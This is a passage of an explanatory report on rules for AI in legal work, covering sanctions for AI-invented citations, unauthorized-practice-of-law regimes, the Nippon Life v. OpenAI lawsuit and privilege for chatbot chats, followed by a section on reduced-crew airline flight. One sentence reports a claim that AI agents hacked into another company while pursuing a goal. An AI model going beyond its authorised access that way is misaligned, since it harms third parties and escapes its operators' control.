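4. Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing evidence disputes in the case, could not find two of the cases and asked about them. The lawyers filed a corrected version that still contained at least six errors.
5. Wilner struck out the brief, refused the client's request for evidence and ordered the firms to pay about $31,100. He did not fine any lawyer individually.

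Wilner wrote that the false cases had almost persuaded him. AI tools produced the cases, but the firms filed them because each group of lawyers assumed that the other had done the research properly. A rule that makes every lawyer responsible does not prevent this unless somebody is assigned to check. SB 574 makes a citation unlawful unless at least one responsible lawyer has verified it, so a firm will need to know which lawyer verified each one.

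Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in violation of professional conduct rules over a brief containing invented authorities. Two received $3,000 sanctions. The judge did not fine the third, who was local counsel, a lawyer whom an outside team engages to help with a case in that court. He said that he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. A lawyer who receives a brief that late has little time to check it before signing.

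Penalties can be much heavier. In October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already ended the case as a sanction, which can hurt the client as well as the lawyer.

Checking citations would not catch every fabrication. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a brief appealing a murder conviction that included police testimony made up by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Finding that error would have required comparing the brief with the trial record. California requires lawyers to personally verify only citations, and a false account of the evidence falls under the looser duty to take reasonable steps.

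### When an agent produces more than a lawyer can reread

AI agents make checking harder because they can complete many steps before a lawyer sees anything. California's updated guidance, which the State Bar's trustees approved in May 2026, gives examples such as revising a pleading several times, preparing responses to requests for evidence and handling the first contact with a client. Lawyers must not let an agent file documents or communicate with a court by itself. An agent also may not give legal advice or make substantive legal decisions without a lawyer's "meaningful" supervision and review. If a firm connects an agent to its email or client files, it must limit the agent's access, and a person must review client information before the agent sends it outside the firm.

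These limits are clear because they apply at a specific moment, when something is about to leave the firm. The guidance is less clear about work inside the firm. Under it, lawyers are responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs", and oversight should be stronger when the AI has more autonomy. An agent may produce thousands of notes, classifications and discarded drafts while preparing one brief. If all of these count as outputs, reviewing them would take most of the time the agent had saved.

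Morris raises the same problem with the "all aspects" wording in the draft comments, which could require lawyers to reconstruct technical operations that they cannot meaningfully inspect. He proposes that they review the material aspects, and that the amount of review depend on how autonomous the system is, whether its sources are traceable and how serious an error would be. A lawyer would approve advice, filings and irreversible actions before they take effect. The firm's managers would test and monitor the tools it had approved, and individual lawyers could otherwise rely on those tools unless they saw warning signs.

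This proposal is more workable than reading everything, and it would also suit large firms, which can afford to test their own tools. The Colorado Bar Association's AI task force likewise recommends closer scrutiny of highly autonomous systems, along with practical guidance for small firms.

Morris also notes that review before filing may not reveal that an AI system left out a decisive document. Suppose an agent searches 40,000 company emails and drafts a motion that cites 60 of them. A lawyer can read all 60 and confirm that the motion describes them correctly, but still not know whether the agent overlooked an email that would lose the case.

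Lawyers already have a method for checking what software leaves out. In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved the use of software to find relevant documents in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. The lawyers trained it on examples, and the agreed procedure included checking a random sample of the documents the software had rejected. If the sample contains many relevant documents, the lawyers must search again. The same check would work on the 39,940 emails that the agent left out of the motion.

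## Law: AI that gives legal help without a lawyer

A court can punish a lawyer who files a brief that cites invented cases, but when a chatbot gives a tenant wrong advice about recovering a deposit, there is no lawyer to hold responsible. American states restrict legal help from unlicensed people through rules on the unauthorized practice of law (UPL), nearly all of which predate chatbots. States now disagree about whether those rules should apply to AI, and the public has already started using AI for legal help.

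### What counts as practising law

Utah's rule, reproduced in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), allows only active, licensed members of the bar to practise law, with listed exceptions. Practising law means representing someone's interests by applying the law to their particular situation to advise them, help them or draft documents for them. Companies count as persons under the rule. A violation can be a crime, and someone harmed by it can sue.

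Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's $1,800 deposit. Anyone in Utah may give general legal information, for example on a website that explains how long landlords have to return deposits. But a friend who reads the lease, concludes that the landlord has missed the deadline and drafts a demand letter may be practising law without a licence, because the friend has applied the law to the tenant's facts. The tenant could write the same letter alone, because the tenant would not be representing another person. A chatbot that has the lease and the dates can also do this analysis and draft the letter.

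Utah's definition of practicing law includes advising and drafting, so it could cover a chatbot that drafts a letter for a tenant, even if the tenant signs and sends it. Unlike a book of forms, the chatbot bases its arguments on the tenant's lease. A working group advising the Utah Supreme Court thinks it would probably count as the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) when self-represented people use ChatGPT for advice on their own problems and for court filings.

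Read literally, the rules also cover products that nobody objects to. Tax software, for example, applies the law to a user's income and produces a document, and the working group notes that no one proposes to shut it down.

The American legal profession did not always have this protection. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts that New Hampshire let every citizen over 21 practise law in 1842, and that Indiana let every voter do so in 1851. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, and said the restriction protected litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century, corporations began competing with lawyers for legal work, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services. The rules have therefore protected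 lawyers from competitors as well as protecting clients.

### Utah's sandbox

In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court opened a "sandbox" in which approved companies could offer services that would otherwise be the unauthorized practice of law (UPL). Staff and a volunteer board vetted each applicant. Approved companies had to report data and undergo audits, and consumers could complain directly to the sandbox.

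The sandbox authorised only one service with little or no lawyer involvement, and the company withdrew without launching it. The sandbox also authorised three software-based services with some lawyer involvement. 1Law handles personal injury and other matters, Superlegal reviews contracts, and Rasa Legal, which has since left the sandbox, helps people clear criminal records.

The working group mostly blames timing, since no powerful language model was available to the public in 2020. The sandbox was also short of expertise, with two full-time employees for most of its life, a board that met monthly, and no technology specialists. Investors lost interest as the rules kept changing. Consumers made few complaints, but this is weak evidence of safety because there were so few services and no comparable count for ordinary lawyers.

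According to the working group, AI became able to handle complex legal tasks in 2025. By then consumers had the software, and its makers had not sought permission through the sandbox. Even SixFifty, a legal technology company that applied early, ended up operating outside the sandbox and relying on disclaimers.

Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 per cent of court filings by people representing themselves, a share that has grown every year since ChatGPT's release. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so the exact figure is uncertain. The figure also leaves out everyone who asked a chatbot about a lease or a will and never went to court. The makers of general chatbots did not have to show any regulator that their products could answer legal questions, and lawyers had no chance to object before millions of people could try them.

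### Exempting legal software

Texas exempted legal software long before generative AI. In the late 1990s Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with legal forms and instructions for using them. A Texas committee that enforces the rules against unauthorised practice of law sued. A federal district court ruled that selling the program was practising law and permanently barred Parsons from selling it in Texas. While the appeal was pending, the legislature changed the law to exempt such software, and the federal appeals court set the ban aside (Fifth Circuit, 1999).

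The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the definition of the practice of law* (1999) exempts books, forms, software and similar products that "clearly and conspicuously" state that they are not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. It does not require a lawyer to help make or check the product. Opponents objected at the time that such software could already question users about their problems and offer legal opinions.

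The Texas law is 27 years old, though Utah's working group calls it recent. That is long enough to check whether disclaimers have protected Texans, but the group's draft cites no evidence on this. Such evidence might be of limited use for judging chatbots, because for most of that time legal software could do little more than fill in forms.

Colorado changed its enforcement policy instead of its law. In September 2025 its Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which enforces UPL rules for the state's Supreme Court, said it would generally not prosecute the makers of legal technology that met certain conditions. IAALS's *Colorado's New Non-Prosecution Policy Seeks to Balance Innovation, Access, and Consumer Safety* lists them:

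- a lawyer supervises the service, or someone oversees its quality;
- the provider says clearly that it is not a licensed lawyer;
- it explains how it handles private and confidential information;
- users acknowledge the nature and limits of the service;
- there is no evidence that the provider has deceived or harmed consumers.

The policy excludes matters involving imprisonment, juvenile detention, safety or custody. It is a three-year pilot that the state plans to evaluate when it ends. Jessica Yates, who heads the office, says in ABA Journal's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* that the policy is meant to help people representing themselves, for instance in a dispute with a landlord or insurance company.

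A company with a tool for Colorado tenants could meet these conditions by having a lawyer test its letters and correct recurring errors. It is much harder to see how a lawyer could supervise a general chatbot that answers questions about every area of law in every state.

The policy also gives companies limited protection. It does not have the force of law, and the office says it is not a "safe harbor", although Utah's draft describes it as one. The office could change its mind, and private parties can still sue. IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, argues that such policies let states gather evidence while permanent rule changes take years. One of its directors sat on the subcommittee that developed this policy, so the institute is not a neutral judge of it.

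The Utah Supreme Court's working group proposed something closer to the Texas law in a draft dated 26 August 2026. The draft would exempt legal services delivered through technology, including AI, from the rule against the unauthorized practice of law if users saw three conspicuous notices. These would state that the tool is not a lawyer and does not provide the same service as one; that attorney-client privilege does not apply, so what the user types could be disclosed and used in litigation; and that the tool can make mistakes and is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. Consumers would keep any other right to sue.

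The group had not decided whether to require a lawyer's involvement, as Colorado does. According to the Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026), the group's members got the impression from an earlier presentation that the court was open to an exemption with disclaimers. The group was due to discuss the draft on 2 September, and as of early December there was no public sign that the court had adopted it.

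A disclaimer rule is most useful to small companies and legal charities, which may otherwise avoid AI for fear of prosecution. It does much less for the person asking the question. A notice that software is no substitute for a lawyer doesn't help a tenant who can't afford one, and it doesn't make a letter drafted by the software any less likely to be wrong.

### New York moves from advice to impersonation

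New York's legislature considered a much stricter approach. Senate Bill 7263 would originally have barred chatbots from giving "substantive" advice in law and other licensed professions if it would be unlawful for an unlicensed human to give it, and would have let users sue (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). A Senate committee approved the bill 6–0 in February 2026, according to StateScoop.

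Some lawyers objected to the bill in that form. The New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), which speaks only for the association's AI committee, supported the bill but objected to covering fields as different as optometry and interior design in one law. The committee wanted to start with professions where mistakes threaten health, safety or constitutional rights. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), agreed that a chatbot with a made-up bar number is a danger, but argued that the bill covered far more than impersonation and left courts to guess where lawful information ended.

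Sateesh Nori, who works in legal services in New York, told Utah's working group in May that the bill could also shut down two of his organisation's tools for people without lawyers. Roxanne AI helps tenants deal with poor housing conditions, and Depositron helps tenants recover security deposits.

Later that month the Senate narrowed the bill. The amended text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025) would forbid a company to "knowingly permit" its chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be illegal for a human. Users could no longer sue under the bill, but the attorney general could seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation. The company would not be liable if a user had deliberately bypassed its safeguards.

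This version would probably allow Depositron to draft a demand letter, as long as it did not pose as a lawyer. The bill does not define impersonation, so a court might have to decide whether a chatbot that only writes like a lawyer is impersonating one. A company could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine, whereas the Texas exemption requires only a disclaimer.

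The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists its last action as referral to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026. The legislature's two-year term ends this month, so unless the bill passes by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### England licenses particular activities

In England and Wales, anyone may give most kinds of legal advice without a licence. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six "reserved" activities, including conducting litigation and speaking for a client in court, that only authorised people and firms may carry out. A chatbot can therefore tell a tenant that the landlord has broken the deposit rules, but a company needs authorisation to run the tenant's court case.

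In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors and their firms, announced that it had authorised Garfield AI, a company that helps small businesses recover unpaid debts, as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. The software guides a business through the small claims process, from a letter demanding payment up to trial. The regulator said that the software would not suggest case law, because it might invent cases, and that it would take a step only after the client had approved it. Named solicitors are accountable for the work. Client approval keeps a human involved at every step, but the client may not know whether the legal argument is sound.

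A dispute about human staff then raised the question of how much of a case a solicitor can delegate. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, in September 2025, a High Court judge held that an employee without authorisation may support a solicitor in conducting litigation but may not conduct it, even under the solicitor's supervision. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives, many of whose members do such work, took the case to the Court of Appeal, arguing that unauthorised staff can carry out the tasks if an authorised person remains responsible.

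If courts treat software like staff, then under the High Court's view a solicitor would have to make the important decisions in every case, which would limit how many cases a firm like Garfield could take on. Under the institute's view, a solicitor could delegate more and concentrate on supervising the system.

Utah's working group rejected the English approach because it thought AI was changing too quickly for anyone to list which activities should need a lawyer. But England's list names steps in a legal matter, such as starting a court case, rather than things software can do, and those steps don't change when the software improves.

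| Place | Instrument | What it asks of AI legal help | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Statute | A clear notice that the product does not replace a lawyer | In force since 1999 |
| Colorado | Enforcement policy | Supervision or quality oversight, disclosures, no deception or harm | Three-year pilot from September 2025 |
| Utah | Draft court rule | Three notices; role of lawyers undecided | No adoption announced |
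| New York | Bill | No impersonation of a professional; a notice is no defence | In the Senate Rules Committee |
| England and Wales | Statute | Nothing for most advice; authorisation for reserved activities | In force |

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

American courts may have to decide whether general chatbots break the rules against unauthorized practice of law (UPL) before most states have changed those rules. On 4 March 2026, the American subsidiary of the Japanese insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. The subsidiary is seeking $10.3 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*.

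The complaint, Nippon Life (2026), gives the insurer's side. Graciela Dela Torre had sued over disability benefits under her employer's insurance. She settled in January 2024 and gave up any further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he reminded her of the release she had signed. As Kalish summarises the allegations, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and it said she had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings in two lawsuits. The filings contained one invented citation.

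Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and aiding an abuse of the courts. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs, and so can neither practise law nor have the knowledge needed to interfere with a contract (Mealey's, *OpenAI*, 2026).

Nippon Life replied that it was suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It argued that the way OpenAI trained the model showed the necessary intent, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. It also cited OpenAI's own report that its AI agents had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which Nippon Life said contradicted the idea that the model merely predicts words.

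Kalish thinks OpenAI "wants to have its cake and eat it too", because it also praises ChatGPT for helping people who represent themselves. But OpenAI can consistently say both, since a legal textbook can be helpful without intending anything. The argument about intent is OpenAI's strongest answer to the interference claim, which requires proof that OpenAI knew of the settlement and deliberately caused Dela Torre to break it. It is a weaker answer to the UPL claim, because the passages of the Illinois statute quoted in the complaint forbid practising law without a licence and do not mention intent. If drafting someone's court papers counts as practising law, showing that ChatGPT drafts them well does not help OpenAI.

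Nippon Life may have chosen the wrong statute, however. It relies on Illinois's older law, aimed at unlicensed individuals, rather than the 1917 ban on corporate legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. If OpenAI wins on the ground that the older law covers only human practitioners, the 1917 law could still apply to chatbots.

The Stanford article argues that the case should be about product liability. It would then depend on how OpenAI designed the system, and neither accuracy nor disclaimers could settle it. A court could ask whether a safer design would have told Dela Torre that her release was probably binding and urged her to get a second opinion from a lawyer. That question seems closer to what went wrong than whether software can hold a licence. According to the complaint, OpenAI also changed its terms in October 2025 to prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored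 legal advice. Such a ban would protect users only if ChatGPT declined to give that advice.

The case was still pending in October, and as of early December there was no public sign of a ruling on OpenAI's motion.

### Can the other side read the chat?

People often have to tell a chatbot damaging facts to get useful advice. If they tell a lawyer the same facts, attorney-client privilege normally keeps the conversation out of court. A separate rule, work-product protection, covers material prepared for litigation. American courts disagree about whether either applies to conversations with AI.

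In *United States v. Heppner*, on 17 February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected documents that a criminal defendant had created with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff held that this alone defeated the claim of privilege. The documents were not protected work product because the defendant had made them without direction from his lawyers. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* contrasts this with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a federal court in Michigan protected the AI material of a woman representing herself. That court reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so giving them information does not disclose it to an opponent.

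The cases are fairly easy to reconcile. Rakoff treated work-product protection as mainly protecting a lawyer's thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had no part in what he typed. Warner had no lawyer, so the thinking behind her case was her own.

Other decisions conflict more directly. Utah's draft cites a Massachusetts court that refused protection in June 2026, reasoning that AI is "a tool not a person" and that nothing ChatGPT produces reveals the thinking of a lawyer or other representative. The Michigan court had also started from the premise that AI is a tool, but reached the opposite result. A New York state court held that a plaintiff could claim work-product protection for his AI use even though chatbot companies collect users' data.

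Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and say it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the decision on the ground that people converse with chatbots. A translator passes on what a client wants to tell a lawyer, while a chatbot answers, so this defence is reasonable when someone uses AI for advice. It is less convincing when a client uses AI to organise notes for a lawyer. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*, Rakoff did not address whether Heppner was preparing something for his lawyer, or whether he had opted out of letting Anthropic train on his material.

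The uncertainty makes it hard to write an accurate disclaimer. Utah's second notice would warn users that what they type is not confidential and could be used in litigation. That warning is prudent after *Heppner*, but it could overstate the danger for someone in Warner's position. A tenant who reads it might leave out the broken window and get advice that fails once the landlord brings the window up.

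### Who is harmed and who complains

The first argument for regulation is that wrong answers can harm the people who rely on them. Utah's working group says AI still gives inaccurate information "with some frequency" to people who represent themselves. A lawyer can look up an invented citation and has a duty to do so, but a tenant without a lawyer may not know where to look. If Nippon Life's account is accurate, relying on ChatGPT led Dela Torre to lose her lawyers and litigate a claim she had already settled.

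Someone harmed this way may have no practical remedy. Consumers can in theory sue the software company, but the working group doubts that people representing themselves could afford to. If bad advice costs the tenant the $1,800 deposit, a lawyer charging $400 an hour would cost as much after four and a half hours. Many AI companies also ask users to waive liability. Lucian Pera, a legal ethics specialist, told the group that some of these waivers may violate state consumer protection laws.

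But many of these users would otherwise have no help. Utah already licenses paralegals to handle some family, eviction and debt cases, because a court task force found in 2015 that these areas had the most people without lawyers. Courtroom5, an AI platform for people representing themselves, has helped tens of thousands of people, according to a report cited by ABA Journal. That figure indicates demand but doesn't measure how many did better in court than they would have alone.

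Opponents of strict UPL rules also point to the finding that lawyers report UPL more often than consumers do. Utah's draft cites legal scholarship from 2014 and 2023 for this, and says that complaints about UPL generally have anti-competitive motives. This is a good reason to be suspicious when lawyers say they are protecting the public, but it is weaker evidence that the public needs no protection, because a self-interested complaint can still be correct. A client with a badly drafted will may never discover the mistake, and the lawyer who later has to deal with it may be the first to notice.

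Few lawsuits have been brought against AI companies over legal help, and only one of the three plaintiffs described here had used the service. That plaintiff was a customer of DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer". MillerKing, a law firm, also sued DoNotPay, but a federal court dismissed the case because the firm had not shown the kind of injury that would give it standing to sue. In the third case, Nippon Life is suing over advice given to its opponent.

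Courts and bar associations have an interest in keeping control of these rules. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations* urges them to reform the rules because they "alone possess the nuanced understanding of legal practice" needed to do it well, and warns that less specialised government bodies may take control if they delay. Courts know more than legislators about how a bad filing affects a case. But the Texas legislature acted in 1999 because a court had banned a program that people wanted to buy, and it is hard to argue that legislators should have left the matter to lawyers.

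Better evidence would help more than further argument about motives. Colorado's evaluation could provide some if it compares people who used AI tools with similar people who had no help, not only with people who had a lawyer.

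## Aviation: two pilots on the flight deck, and systems that act without them

The autopilot flies an airliner for most of its journey, but European rules require two pilots on commercial jets and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise. In 2025 researchers working for Europe's regulator concluded that nobody could yet show that this is as safe as current practice. But in a few emergencies, aviation gives machines more authority than medicine or law does. When two aircraft are about to collide, pilots must follow a computer's instructions even if a human controller's instructions conflict with them.

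### How the flight engineer disappeared

Until the 1980s most large airliners carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, who sat at a panel behind the pilots and managed the fuel, electrical power, hydraulics and engines. Smaller jets such as the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 had flown without one since the 1960s, but the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main union of American airline pilots, still wanted three people in the cockpit. United Airlines carried a third pilot in its 737s for years under its agreement with the union.

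The dispute peaked when Boeing and Airbus designed larger aircraft for two pilots. In early 1981 ALPA threatened a national stoppage, but called it off when the Reagan administration agreed to appoint a task force. The union agreed to accept its findings. The chairman, John McLucas, had once run the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. The other members were a NASA test pilot and an Air Force general. In July 1981 they reported that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely and that safety did not justify adding a third. Boeing then converted 767s it had already built with a flight engineer's station.

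Flying has become much safer since then. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death had fallen from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, training and warning systems all contributed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of removing the engineer. But such an improvement would be hard to explain if two-pilot crews, which became the norm over the same period, had been seriously dangerous.

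ALPA's opponents can fairly cite this precedent when the union objects to a further cut, but it has limits. In 1981 two-pilot jets had been in service for about 15 years, and the task force could compare their accident record with that of three-person crews. No airline has such a record for large jets with one pilot at the controls. By 1981 automation had also taken over much of the engineer's gauge monitoring, and the two remaining pilots could still check each other.

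### One pilot flying and one asleep

Manufacturers have proposed two kinds of smaller crew. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), two pilots would be on board, but during the cruise one would fly alone while the other slept. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot would fly the whole journey. Between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault applied for approval of eMCO to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation safety regulator. EASA says SiPO might follow "at a later stage".

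The savings would come on long flights, which carry a third and sometimes a fourth pilot so that the pilots can take turns sleeping. With eMCO, two pilots could take turns instead. Airbus presents the idea as a benefit to pilots, who could "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase".

Pilots already fly alone for short periods. European guidance allows "controlled rest", in which one pilot naps for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control. Under eMCO, the other pilot would be alone for two to two and a half hours. AviTrader reported that Andrea Boiardi, an EASA official, considered the most advanced aircraft, such as the Airbus A350, suitable for solo flying in cruise because they exceed the minimum certification standards.

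Single-pilot operations (SiPO) have a precedent in small aircraft. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists business jets that regulators have certified for one pilot, including the Pilatus PC-24 and the HondaJet. According to the report, regulators tolerate this partly because fewer people would die in a crash. An airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers.

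### What the EASA study did

EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study both ideas, with EU research funding. EASA's *Baseline Risk Assessment Framework* (2023) set the test in advance that eMCO should offer a level of safety equivalent to flying with two pilots. The group published its results in June 2025.

Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined how about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a fuel leak, would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

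| | Munich experiment | Braunschweig experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Airbus A350 | Airbus A320 |
| Crews | Nine, each flying two scenarios | Five, each flying one scenario |
| Pilot left alone | The first officer | The captain |
| Resting pilot | Waited outside, awake | Slept in the cockpit seat |
| Emergency | A passenger's worsening illness in one scenario, two hydraulic failures in the other | The destination airport closed, then an engine caught fire |
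| Main subject | Workload and decisions | Grogginess, fatigue and boredom |

Both experiments were small. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier planned to have ten crews visit Braunschweig twice each, but after ten months of recruiting they had five crews, who each came once (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, 2025). They list possible reasons for the shortfall, including the lack of pay, the hours, and the political sensitivity of eMCO among pilots.

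That sensitivity limited publicity throughout the project. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) records that EASA asked the researchers to stop promoting their own website, and that they avoided social media and public conferences. They did consult Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, pilots' unions, the airlines' trade association and the FAA.

### What the study found

**Incapacitation.** A pilot may faint, fall ill or become confused, and a colleague in the next seat will usually notice. In an older simulation that Zon and Roelen cite, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. Zon and Roelen found no instrument that could match a human colleague, especially when the signs were subtle. Cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but a pilot who fell ill at a random moment would then wait seven and a half minutes on average for somebody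 to notice, five times the average in the simulation. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989 in which 51 pilots became incapacitated on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely each time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all attributed to flights with a single pilot. Those flights used smaller aircraft with less automation, and a modern airliner with one pilot at the controls would also have a second asleep on board, so the figures overstate the danger to such an airliner.

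Milder problems are much more common. In the survey, pilots reported noticing "subtle" incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or more than once a year for a pilot who flies 800 hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include plain tiredness.

**Fatigue.** In Braunschweig, four of the five pilots left alone reported high levels of fatigue, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The experiment made this more likely, because the pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep, could not have coffee or food while flying, and kept still to avoid waking their colleagues. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so Fischer and colleagues could not tell how much of the fatigue came from being alone. One captain suggested that in an emergency the exhausted pilot at the controls might be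 a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up.

The literature suggests that **sleep inertia**, the grogginess that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. But the studies behind the project's review tested healthy adults in laboratories. None involved pilots, as Fischer told an FAA doctor at a meeting recorded in *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop* (Ferraiuolo, 2024).

In the Braunschweig experiment, the engine caught fire about four minutes after the sleeping pilot woke. These crews took an average of 1.0 minute to press the engine's fire button, compared with 0.9 minutes for crews in which that pilot had been awake for an hour. They took 6.1 minutes to clear the warning, compared with 2.3, but one crew accounted for much of the difference and this step was not urgent. One of the three pilots who had just woken judged himself unfit to help, and his captain did both jobs.

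The Munich crews had a rule that a returning captain must not act or take part in decisions for 15 minutes. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, report that five of the nine captains broke it during the medical emergency and six during the hydraulic failure. These captains had not been asleep, so the wait seemed more pointless. But a safety case for eMCO can hardly rely on captains doing nothing in a real emergency, and a groggy captain may not know how impaired he is.

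A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave no time to follow such a rule. At 35,000 feet, a person can think clearly for perhaps 15 to 30 seconds after the loss. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time.

Airline pilots constantly check each other's work. In eight of the 18 Munich flights, the first officer diverted without waiting for the captain to return and recover. Four crews later changed the airport the first officer had chosen. One first officer had picked a closed airport and realised this when he explained his choice to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because a second warning sounded.

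These mistakes show how a second person helps, but the experiment doesn't measure how many more mistakes a lone pilot makes, because nobody flew the same scenarios with two pilots throughout. Two pilots can also choose badly together. Three crews left the thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft after landing, out of their calculations. They flew about an hour further to reach a long runway in London, although the display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch could not determine whether the crews left the reversers out deliberately.

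The results may also make eMCO look better than it is. Several pilots said the A350's automation made the hydraulic failure manageable, and that the failure would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus. Even so, three of the nine first officers rated their mental workload at about eight out of ten or higher.

The pilot flying alone would have to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go a little more than two hours on average between visits to the toilet. Pilots in Braunschweig thought this might be a bigger problem than fatigue. A pilot who could not wait would have to wake the other one, who would then be groggy while the first was away.

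### Why the burden of proof mattered

Zon and Roelen concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that eMCO is unsafe. If pilots' unions had been required to prove it dangerous, the same evidence would also have been insufficient, because it covered only 14 crews and their response to the engine fire was barely slower. The result depended on who had the burden of proof, which EASA had placed on those who wanted the change.

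The manufacturers made it harder to show equivalence by not describing their systems to the researchers, because a missing answer counts against the applicant under an equivalence test. They said, for example, that eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot's condition, but did not explain how. Zon and Roelen repeatedly noted that they could not estimate how well such equipment would work.

Airlines could not easily supply the missing evidence by trying eMCO on real flights. A pathology laboratory can compare a machine with its staff on 30,000 slides because it will find enough errors to count. Fatal airline accidents are far rarer. The International Air Transport Association counted seven in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. An airline flying 100 eMCO flights a day would need almost 160 years to complete 5.8 million. Regulators therefore have to rely on simulators, data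 about smaller failures, and an argument about why each hazard is under control.

The manufacturers have a reasonable complaint about the study's baseline. EASA acknowledged that the study used "the current cockpit design", while eMCO is supposed to use a better one. The agency called the result "aligned with expectations" because it had already said that cockpits would have to change. The study established that today's cockpit is not ready for eMCO and identified what a new one would have to do, but it did not determine whether such a cockpit could be safe enough.

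### The unions' campaign

International federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) submitted an information paper, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, to the 2025 Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards. The paper argues that a second pilot does more than step in when a colleague collapses. Two pilots sitting together notice each other's errors, share the work when something unexpected happens and communicate without speaking. Inexperienced pilots also learn from experienced ones, which matters when many older pilots are about to retire. Some of the pilots in Braunschweig raised the same concern about training.

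The federations quoted the EASA study and said they "concur" that the risks are "beyond tolerable levels", but the study found only that nobody could yet show equivalent safety. Their strongest argument, about cross-checking, does not depend on this exaggeration.

They also argued that eMCO would raise airlines' costs, while describing it as an attempt to cut labour costs. Both could be true if the attempt failed. Zon and Roelen expected new equipment and training costs and no savings, but they assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. The saving that interests manufacturers depends on letting two pilots work a flight that now needs three. If regulators changed the limits to allow this, eMCO could save airlines a great deal of money and eliminate pilot jobs.

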